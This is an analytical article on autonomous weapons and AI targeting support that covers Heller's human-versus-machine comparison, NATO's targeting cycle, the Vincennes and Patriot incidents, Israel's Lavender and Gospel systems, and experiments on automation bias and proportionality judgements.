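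He also answers critics who complain about the limits of testing by pointing out that no exercise prepares a soldier for everything either. A weapon can train without rest, whereas no army can make a recruit truly fear for his life in an exercise. This is a good reply about training, but a thousand weapons with the same faulty update may all make the same mistake, while a thousand badly trained soldiers will make somewhat different ones. The risk is practical, because Klonowska found that engineers keep altering software in use. A fair trial would therefore have to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and armies would have to repeat it after significant updates.

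Heller then challenges Schwarz and Renic to say whether they reject the comparison altogether or only expect machines to do worse. If they reject it, they would forbid AWS even if these weapons killed fewer civilians. If they expect machines to do worse, they should change their minds if machines do better. He says that evidence could refute his position but not theirs. But Schwarz and Renic make claims of both kinds, and their claims about brittle software can be tested. Heller's prediction that machines will "one day" do better is harder to refute than he thinks, because it sets no deadline. His standard for a particular weapon in a particular setting does not have this weakness.

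### Soldiers and machines that work together

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that the humans and machines being compared often exist separately. She notes that many states intend to combine people with AI, and that Britain's 2022 defence strategy makes such teams the default. Like Greipl, she thinks that people's assumptions remain in the software even when a weapon fires by itself. "Humans vs. AWS" does not address how armies arrange these combinations and with what consequences, which she thinks is the useful question.

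Heller accepts that combinations of humans and machines need study but says that some states, especially poorer ones, will use AWS as direct replacements for soldiers. His example is a Ukrainian drone that, according to the *New York Times*, flew itself once it had locked onto a target. The drone replaced the pilot for the last part of the flight, but this does not show that it replaced whoever chose the target. Researchers could use procurement records and studies of units in the field to find out how common full replacement is.

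Bo also asks what the machine's error rate would be compared with. There are few statistics on soldiers' targeting mistakes, and states have not agreed how many errors would make a weapon unlawful. She notes that in medicine, people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people. She thinks accuracy rates are of limited use as a benchmark, but Heller objects that she never explains why.

A single accuracy figure is little help in deciding whether anyone, human or machine, should attack in a given place. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians, and it scans a market where ten of the 1,000 people present are fighters. It will flag nine or ten of the fighters and about fifty civilians. In a trench where everyone is a fighter, the same system would flag no civilians. A soldier with the same error rates would do no better in the market,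 so the example does not count against machines.

Bo's deeper objection, taken from the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, is that the comparison equates an algorithm's output with a human judgement. The label "combatant, 95 per cent" is a classification, whereas a commander who decides to attack has also weighed the setting and the alternatives. Heller replies that critics keep asserting this without explaining why telling a pickup truck from a tank takes more than knowing what each looks like. He is right about that example, but the objection is much stronger for decisions on proportionality. More data about recognition would not answer it there, because the disagreement is about what kind of act the law requires.

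Klonowska and Woodcock extended these criticisms in a joint chapter, which the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises. They argue that claims that AI is faster, more accurate and more certain help states justify large investments, and that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations about real warfare. They also argue that contrasting AI with people hides how each changes the other's work. They want lawyers to examine these interactions, both in detail and as a whole, to find out whether an army that targets with AI still meets its obligations.

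An army can still usefully compare whole arrangements, such as a headquarters with the software and one without it. Klonowska and Woodcock's advice would help it decide what to measure. Heller's standard can apply to these arrangements instead of to a machine and a human soldier, so a state could still have to show that a new arrangement protected civilians at least as well as the old one.

Heller himself moves in this direction when he discusses decision-support software. Bo fears that it may "hamper" users by shaping their choices. Heller answers that "enable" would be a better word if the software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, and that only evidence can show which happens. He accepts that people often trust software too much, but stresses that they may also ignore it when it is right. Ignoring it kills civilians if the software has correctly identified an aircraft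 as harmless, as it could have done for the Vincennes. If the software correctly proposes an attack and an officer refuses, the army loses a military opportunity, which may still mean deaths among the officer's own troops. A trial should record these outcomes separately, since an army might otherwise count an officer's caution as a failure.

Heller therefore concludes that people should be in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons and out of it if we can. But whether a weapon can be trusted usually depends on the circumstances. The same program may be reliable over open water and unreliable in a village, and an operator may be there to deal with the cases where it goes wrong.

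Comparing machines with soldiers attack by attack also leaves out the number of attacks. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike and the army then carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. In his 2023 article, Heller writes that the most persuasive objection to AWS is a related one, that democracies may go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers die. He adds that most weapons of the past century had the same effect, so he considers it an objection to modern warfare in general. He may be right, but anyone who judges weapons by their consequences still has to count the deaths from additional strikes and wars.

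## Where the decision to attack is made

Heller's comparison works only if the decision to attack belongs either to a soldier or to a weapon, which critics of the human-machine binary deny. Outsiders can test the critics' claim against armed forces' written procedures for deciding on attacks.

### Six phases

NATO plans its attacks through a joint targeting cycle. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof describes how the cycle works in practice, drawing on the targeting courses, exercises and wargames she attended and on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. She objects that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on the cycle's fifth phase, when someone uses a weapon, and neglects the decisions that lead up to it.

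Before the targeting cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, on which all member states sit, decides that NATO will intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots.

| Phase | Who acts | What software contributes | Legal judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The joint force commander, with subordinate commanders | Managing the workflow | Which people and things are off limits, and what limits on civilian harm apply |
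| 2. Target development | Intelligence analysts, targeting staff and legal advisers, then the commander | Finding and labelling objects, matching them to profiles, comparing sources, ranking targets | Whether each target is a lawful military objective |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists | Estimating a weapon's effects and the collateral damage | How much civilian harm to expect, and which precautions would reduce it |
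| 4. Decision and assignment | The joint force commander | Managing the workflow | Whether the target is still lawful and the expected harm is not excessive |
| 5. Planning and execution | Planners in the assigned unit, then the crew | Navigation, timing of release, guidance | Whether this object is the approved target, and what further precautions are feasible |
| 6. Assessment | The crew and intelligence staff | Assessing damage, in some systems | Whether the attack was lawful |

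The phases overlap, and the results of the sixth feed back into the first. According to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, American forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and even automate their targeting workflows. But RUSI regards the seamless connection of every sensor, commander and weapon as more a vision than a reality. Sari likewise finds software in use at every stage of target selection, but no system that automates the whole process.

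Target development is one of the longest phases. Before anyone proposes bombing an oil refinery, for instance, analysts need to know how it works, because a hit in the wrong place could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant. Such analysis can take months. Other staff then check the intelligence, legal advisers review the target, and a board presents it to the commander, who may approve, reject or suspend it. Ekelhof heard one estimate at the Pentagon that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

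Software entered this phase because people could not keep up with the material. When Ekelhof wrote, monitoring the video from one drone took at least three technicians, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what the drones recorded. They spent about 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets, which Project Maven was meant to take over. But a program that labels a vehicle as a weapon, or leaves a clip out, also affects which targets reach the commander. Israel's Gospel and Lavender affect this more directly because they propose targets. Sari thinks checking the intelligence is harder to automate, because judging whether a source is credible can rarely be reduced to a formula.

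The third phase has used software for much longer. One program, the Capability Analysis Tool, calculates how effective a weapon will be, and another, DCiDE, estimates collateral damage. Ekelhof stresses that this estimate is uncertain. The commander uses it to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, but she has to assess the military advantage and weigh the harm against it herself.

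### A pilot with little to decide

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, Ekelhof follows one planned strike. An F-16 has to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. It carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. Neither the aircraft nor the bomb is an autonomous weapon system.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a file with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact point to hit and the recommended number and type of bombs. The file also includes an estimate that the risk of collateral damage is low if she takes certain precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target.

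The pilot then works through six steps called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, she flies to coordinates that are already in the computer. Fixing a target normally means confirming with sensors what it is, but she cannot see this one, so she relies on the aircraft's systems and on the people who validated the target. Tracking takes no effort because the compound does not move. At the target step, someone would usually consider the law and the danger to civilians, but here she only has to load the coordinates. Because the risk to civilians is low, her superiors may let her strike without calling for approval. Once she is in range, the computer displays a suggested release time and she presses a switch to drop the bomb, which pilots call "pickling". Afterwards she may be able to report little more than that the bomb hit. She never gathers intelligence about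 the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

An ordinary raid by a crewed aircraft might therefore fail Article 36's test of meaningful human control. Ekelhof would ask whether the military organisation has meaningful control, and thinks it is a mistake to ask this about the pilot, because many people, and sometimes machines, share control across the whole targeting cycle.

She chose an example in which the pilot has unusually little to do. If a target turns up unexpectedly, staff compress the cycle into minutes. The pilot may then know even less, perhaps not what kind of target it is, or may have to make much of the legal judgement herself.

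The raid shows that the decision to attack can be made before anyone releases a weapon. It gives much less support to the claim that no human decision can be isolated, because it involved several. The legal adviser judged the compound to be a military objective, and the commander approved it. A court could ask each of them what they knew at the time. The law already deals with decisions divided among several people. When states negotiated Article 57, Switzerland and Austria argued that its duties could realistically fall only on senior commanders. Sari reports that the dominant view is now broader. The British military manual gives responsibility to anyone with some discretion in how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The pilot in the rain has hardly any discretion, so most of the responsibility for verifying the target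 lies with people on the ground.

The critics' argument is stronger about what these people believed. Ekelhof describes people and technologies as links in a chain, in which each decision limits the ones after it. If a program left out the clip that showed families living in the compound, the adviser and the commander would each have made a distinct decision, but both would have relied on an understanding of the compound that the program had helped to create. An investigator can tell who did what, but will find it much harder to say how much of the commander's belief came from the software.

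The same cycle can also support a permissive conclusion. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations a state may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that it follows steps like NATO's and that people decide when and how to use the weapons. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that human control over the trigger pull will not protect civilians adequately. It recommends a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing.

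Early decisions go out of date, however. Ekelhof mentions that insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre and then leave, and that local people may be back inside a week later. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, which Sari cites, therefore require staff to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved list. Roorda's argument works for a compound that analysts have watched until the last hour, but it is much weaker for a weapon that searches an area for half a day after launch.

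### Whether writing a profile counts as selecting

Such a weapon needs a target profile, a description of what it may attack. Someone has to write the profile, so it is not obvious that the weapon selects anything. Diplomats in Geneva have argued about this for years, and Sari has followed their drafts. The chair's text of 5 June 2026 describes an AWS as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. Under this text, a weapon still counts as an AWS if people set the characteristics of its potential targets, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

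Under the draft, then, writing a profile does not count as selecting the target. Sari considers it an early part of selection, because in military doctrine staff select targets gradually, repeatedly applying political, operational and legal criteria until a few candidates remain.

If the definition covers only systems that identify, select *and* engage targets by themselves, a system that lacks one of these functions falls outside it. If "select" means giving final approval, a system might be excluded merely because a person approves everything it proposes. Some delegations therefore wanted "and/or", while others feared that a looser definition would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. Sari accepts the worry about nominal approval but thinks "or" is the wrong remedy, because it treats identifying and selecting as jobs that can be wholly human or wholly automatic. He would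 use "select" for both jobs and ask which tasks people do before activation and which they leave to the machine.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. The attacker has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, classify the object under the law, and confirm that it is the one the weapon will hit. Sari calls the last part individuation.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to a set area and searches for radar signals. It compares them with a library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have already decided that such radars are military objectives and set how close a match must be. The weapon gathers some of the information, checks it against the library and picks out the particular radar to attack. It has little to interpret, because the signal it uses to recognise a hostile radar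 is also what makes the radar hostile.

Sari's other model is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Operators normally assign each bomb its target, but Sari imagines a similar system that searches for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns at unknown locations. People again settle the legal classification in advance, but this system recognises a gun by learned visual features. How well it identifies guns depends on how closely those features match what makes the object a lawful target. The system also ranks what it finds and must track a moving vehicle until impact. Sari thinks that if the system kept adjusting the features by itself, it would be harder to distinguish applying a person's legal classification from making a new one.

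Sari's analysis counts against the strongest version of the descriptive claim, because he can list what people and machines each did even though they select the target together. But the list doesn't show how much each influenced the choice. For example, the person who approved the profile of a self-propelled gun may never have known which features the software had learned.

### Minutes to decide

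Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her study because a crew under attack has no time for an elaborate targeting process. Automation was already part of defence against attack in the late 1950s, when the American SAGE system began to combine reports from many radars into tracks of incoming aircraft and show operators which defences were within range. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, operators gave the orders, but SAGE could later send updates straight to the units that fired.

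The USS Vincennes had a much more advanced system when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The US Navy's inquiry found from the ship's recordings that crew members reported that the climbing airliner was descending and that its civilian identification code was a military one. The large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude, so he depended on a small readout or on what his crew told him. The ship's radio warnings got no reply, and the captain fired two missiles about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

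On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, a symbol on the operators' screen indicated that a missile that homes in on radars was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry also found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. Ten days later, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ekelhof considers the American investigations of that incident still relevant to automated weapons.

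In the Vincennes case, investigators could separate the crew's mistake from the system's output because they had a record of both, although the display had made the mistake harder to correct. In the Tornado case, the system itself was wrong. The operators decided to fire, but with only a minute to act and one alarming symbol in front of them, they had little basis for questioning the system's classification. Much of the decision had been made long before the Tornado appeared, by the people who chose the recognition criteria. Reporting only that a human approved the launch would be accurate in both cases but would obscure this difference.

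Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such incidents reveal a general pattern in air-defence systems. At least 89 armed forces use these systems, and diplomats mostly regard them as unproblematic because people operate them under strict limits. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of twenty-eight systems and studied failures of four, including those involving the Vincennes and the Patriot. They found that operators had moved from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. The remaining role is small but "impossibly complex", because the operator has to notice a rare error in a fast system that she may not fully understand.

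Bode and Watts call this human control meaningless in two senses. In some engagements, the task is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate at all. And over decades, as armed forces have handed more tasks to machines, "human control" has come to refer to less. Bode and Watts argue that this has created an unspoken norm under which governments regard a reduced human role as appropriate. They fear the norm will undercut any standard that diplomats agree on in Geneva.

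The evidence for the operators' difficulties is good, but it comes from four sets of failures. It cannot show how often operators stopped a system from making a mistake, since such cases seldom lead to an inquiry. The claim about a norm is harder to establish. Many states may have bought similar systems because missiles are fast, without forming any view of what people ought to do. Internal manuals that treated brief supervision as sufficient for other, slower weapons would be stronger evidence of one.

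Bode and Watts also disagree with Ekelhof about where control matters most. They think the interaction between person and machine at the point of use is decisive, and that control during research and development cannot replace it. An operator needs to understand how the system identifies targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the output and stop the attack. The two accounts differ partly because they describe different kinds of attack. The F-16 pilot's ignorance matters less because dozens of people may have examined the compound before he took off. Nobody had examined the Tornado as a target, so the minute the operators had was the only time anyone could have recognised it.

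### Drones that finish the attack alone

Small attack drones in Ukraine are a harder case for the critics. A pilot usually steers such a drone by radio and watches its camera feed. Jamming can break the connection, and so can hills and buildings as the drone descends, often just before it hits. Manufacturers have therefore added software that keeps the drone on course after the pilot locks on to a target.

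There is less public evidence about loitering munitions than about the Vincennes or the Patriot. Bode writes only that loitering munitions in general "appear to have the potential" to apply force without human intervention. The reports on Ukraine that she and Heller cite suggest that some drones complete an attack without a pilot, but do not establish how much of the choice is left to the software after the signal is lost. It is similarly unclear what the Turkish Kargu-2 did in Libya in 2020. A UN panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that, even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the weapon carried out the earlier stages of target selection on board.

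Two hypothetical attacks show why it matters where the decision to attack is made. In one, the operator sees a tank, places a marker on it and confirms the attack. The signal fails when the drone is 500 metres away, and the software keeps the drone pointed at the tank. In the other, the operator sends a drone towards a wood where he expects enemy vehicles. The signal fails before he sees any, and the software attacks the first object that matches its profile of a tank.

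Neither drone has a pilot in its last seconds. But the drone sent to the wood would have hit a different tank if one had been parked there instead, while the other drone would have ignored any tank except the one its operator marked. The human-machine binary captures a real difference here, because a person looked at the particular object in only one of the attacks, and Article 57 requires the attacker to verify that object. The June 2026 draft draws the same line. Its definition of an AWS excludes the drone aimed at the marked tank, because a person determined that specific target, but includes the drone sent to the wood.

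Saying only that people and machines decided together is correct for both attacks, but it leaves out the difference between them, which is what a military lawyer most needs to know. Barad's theory can accommodate that difference because it treats boundaries as real once practices have established them. The difference is harder to reconcile with Arvidsson's doubt that anyone can still meaningfully distinguish the human from the weapon.

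The critics could reply that the operator may have noticed the tank only because the software had drawn a box around it. That would make his choice less independent, but he would still have had a chance to see that the "tank" was a tractor, whereas nobody had that chance in the wood.

The attack with the marker can still go wrong after a person has chosen the target. If the tank's crew climb out with their hands up after the signal fails, nobody can call the drone off. Many older weapons, such as artillery shells, have the same problem. It therefore matters how long the drone flies alone and how much can change in that time. The software may also lose the tank in smoke and lock on to a lorry beside it. The drone would arguably remain outside the draft's definition because a person determined the specific target, even though the software determined what it hit.

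Finding out how often this happens would be difficult. The pilot's video stops when the signal does, and the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone recorded on board. Unless a second drone was filming, investigators would have only the operator's account of what he marked and the wreck of what the drone hit.

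## How people judge targets that software proposes

An officer who approves targets at a headquarters usually has a file, some time and perhaps a colleague to ask, which is more than a drone operator has after losing his signal. But the officer protects people on the ground only if he can tell a good proposal from a bad one when software chooses which files he sees. Journalists have described how one army ran such approvals, and psychologists have tested people on simpler versions of the task.

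### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used at least two systems in Gaza that propose targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings and facilities that militants may be using, while Lavender picks out people. According to The Conversation, a former intelligence officer called Gospel "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the army when someone Lavender has marked comes home, often to his family.

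Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Abraham (2024) for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in +972 magazine. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their account, the officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. They said that people with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point, and that the army knew Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants.

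According to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. One source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

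If one name in ten did not belong on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack them all. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them, so on this account the officer's approval hardly reduced the software's errors.

The army says the software's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The army's statement and the officers' account could both be true, because someone who looks at a file for 20 seconds and approves it has formally made the decision.

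The claim that officers spent only seconds on each name was probably wrong, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), who cite later reporting by the Washington Post in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had decided to accept. This would not reduce the number of mistakes, but it would make them more a result of policy than of hurried officers, like the thresholds that Klonowska found other forces setting in advance. Establishing how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would require the army's own logs.

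Evidence from more recent wars is mostly about speed. Kahn and her co-authors cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran in 2026. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ukraine uses the Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. None of these figures measures how often officers rejected a proposal or whether they were right to reject it.

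### Counting wrong approvals

A simple formula shows what difference the officer makes:

wrong targets approved = proposals × share that are wrong × chance that the officer approves a wrong one

Suppose, for illustration, that the software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. An officer who approves 95 per cent of the wrong ones lets 95 through, while one who approves 40 per cent lets 40 through. The more careful officer therefore prevents 55 more wrongful attacks. But if a faster program produces 5,000 proposals with the same share of errors, the more careful officer lets 200 through, more than twice as many as the less careful one did before. Bo thinks that the speed and scale of systems like Lavender create more potential for error than autonomous weapons do, and the example shows how she could be right even if officers check reasonably well.

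An officer can also reduce the last term to zero by rejecting every proposal. The army would then lose the 900 correct ones, so it also has to count the correct proposals that officers reject.

Calculating the last term from two separate tests may give the wrong answer, because officers may judge a target differently when software has proposed it. Suppose an army finds that 10 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong. It then gives its officers ordinary files without the software, and they mistake a civilian for a fighter in 20 cases out of 100. Multiplying these rates predicts 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 proposals.

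But unlike most civilians, the 100 people whom the software wrongly proposes looked like fighters to it, and many of them will look like fighters to the officer too. Say that 60 of them have files that would make most people suspicious, and the officer approves nine in ten of these. The other 40 are on the list because of glitches such as a mistyped phone number, and he approves one in ten. He then approves 58 in total, almost three times the prediction, even though both error rates were measured correctly.

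Bo gives the example of some targeting systems that treat regularly changing one's phone number, combined with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant. People who have fled their homes may also change phones often. An officer who also associates this behaviour with combatants is unlikely to notice the mistake, as in Greipl's example of the civilian who walks differently.

He also knows that the software has marked the man, whereas he knew no such thing about anyone in the test. This may make him check less carefully or become suspicious of the software. Neither test can show which, because the effect appears only when the officer and the software work together. An army could measure this effect by secretly adding proposals it knows are wrong to the officers' normal work, counting how many they approve, and stopping those before anyone acts on them.

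### What the experiments found

Experiments on advice from software come closer to measuring the last term. Psychologists use "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In an early large study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent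 for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the middle group know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI's advice was wrong, their statistical model predicted that a cadet would switch to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for someone in the comparison group. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way,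 while this information made almost no difference to the comparison group.

This gives some support to the view that armies can train officers to use such software well, but the cadets were also much better at the task from the start. In practice rounds without advice or time pressure, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The comparison group identified only 52 per cent, little better than chance, so its members had good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and other students. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

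The 8.3 per cent figure counts only people who changed their answer to match the AI's mistake, so it cannot be used as the last term in the formula. Someone who had already made the same mistake would also approve the wrong target, and would feel surer about it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful. The paper says the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, that should be only about half of the trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 such trials. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them. The figure therefore probably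 includes many people who were right at first and had no reason to switch, because the advice agreed with them.

Other participants have been much easier to mislead. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and displayed for 0.65 seconds. One image then returned without its mark. Participants had to remember how it had been marked, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3 per cent of cases in a first experiment with 135 people and 67.3 per cent in a second with 423. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the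 second.

Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Changing their minds was sensible given that belief, but they had no evidence for it because nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and his co-authors state that the task was not meant to resemble real targeting.

The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft in front of them with a guide, whereas the people in Holbrook's experiments had only a fading memory of a picture. The studies differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but people plausibly resist bad advice better when they can check it against something. An officer who has the original video is more like the cadets, and one who has only a name and a score is more like Holbrook's participants.

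In all of these experiments, people also gave their own answer before receiving advice. Someone reviewing a list like Lavender's has no first answer, because he sees only people the software has already marked. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much such a list influences him. An army could mix in files of people the software had not marked and ask reviewers to judge each file before telling them whether the person was marked, but it would lose much of the speed for which it bought the software.

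Some of this influence has little to do with machines. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was wrong half the time. On average, participants followed the wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces if they thought it came from AI and on 16.7 if they thought it came from people. The two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed guidance overall. An earlier group without guidance had judged about 67 per cent of faces correctly. At that rate, participants would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 faces without guidance, so the AI's guidance misled them on roughly five more.

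Deferring to targeting software differs from deferring to staff, which officers have always done. An officer can ask an analyst why she suspects a man, and an analyst who proposes 37,000 names will attract attention.

Medicine provides the clearest evidence that separate error rates for humans and machines mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

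Over the 40 later images, the inexperienced radiologists' average error rate works out at roughly 38 per cent. A hospital that put this average into the formula would expect them to misread 38 of every 100 images that the software had labelled wrongly, but they actually misread about 80. Experience helped considerably, but even the experts misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

An officer's error rate may also depend on how confident the software appears. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people generally gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Yet they made less effort when the AI was confident, so a person who trusts software too little can still fail to check it enough.

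For fact-checking, Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones. In targeting, this would leave nobody to catch the mistakes the AI makes when it is confident, and it would be hard to reconcile with Article 57's duty to verify targets.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to officers doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that experiments on the public exaggerate the problem for trained people with time to think, though officers with only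 twenty seconds per name would lose much of that advantage.

People also under-trust software, as Heller argues. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computing students tended to disagree with recommendations about cyber threats when these came from AI. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with the help of automatic cues. They relied on the cues about as much as they should have, but the cues did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

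The experiments do not support a single figure for how often officers approve wrong targets, but they make it hard to believe that a person's judgement stays the same whatever the software displays. The same radiologists did well or badly depending on whether the software's suggestion was right, as critics of the human-machine binary would expect. But researchers could show this only by recording the radiologists' answers and the software's separately, so it can be possible to tell human and machine errors apart even when they depend on each other.

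### Weighing harm to civilians

An officer who has correctly identified a target must still judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. Taylor Kate Woodcock argued in 2023 that decision-support software can change how commanders reason about this, even when they make the final decision. She distinguished software that recommends a judgment on proportionality from software that only supplies information for that judgment.

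Woodcock thinks that software which recommends a verdict is unfit for judging whether an attack is proportionate. A program trained on past attacks compares a new attack with patterns in its data, but the law requires a judgement about the new attack in its own circumstances. Like Kalpouzos, she stresses that civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Commanders learn what is reasonable through shared training and experience. The judgement also requires valuing human life, which she does not think a machine can do.

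Commanders also learn from past cases, but they can recognise the importance of something that has never mattered before. A commander may know that, since yesterday, the road beside an ammunition depot has been the only way out of a besieged district. The program cannot take this into account if nobody has recorded it. A program trained on past approvals would also learn what commanders had accepted, including attacks they should have refused, and no court has ruled on enough attacks to supply better examples.

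Woodcock objects less strongly to software that supplies information. She warns that its unreliability in unfamiliar conditions, its biases and its opacity may shape the commander's reasoning. The software also favours whatever its designers could measure. A commander who sees an estimate of four deaths may give less thought to the attack's effect on the only bakery in the area, because the software gives no figure for it.

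In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) traces "quantification logics" from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. She argues that relying too heavily on computational models could displace the judgement the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. She also stresses that armies must exhaust their precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality.

One of her subjects is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. Suppose the cut-off is ten and the software estimates nine. The strike doesn't need higher approval, but staff still need to judge whether nine deaths would be excessive given what the army would gain, and whether it could wait until evening, when the building would be empty. Busy staff may skip these questions and treat the estimate as permission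 to strike.

Dorsey's own history shows that armies did this long before they had AI, so the software cannot be the only cause. It may strengthen the habit by making estimates quicker to produce and making them look more precise. Researchers with access to strike records could check whether estimates bunched just below the cut-off after the software arrived. If they did, staff were probably adjusting their estimates or their plans to fit the number. A change of plan that spared civilians would be welcome, so the researchers would also have to compare the estimates with actual deaths.

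Defenders of the software reply that it may also reveal civilians whom people would miss. Kahn and her co-authors cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Software might also compare drone video from a whole week and find that fourteen people sleep in a house where analysts had counted five. The commander would then have a better idea of whom the attack might kill.

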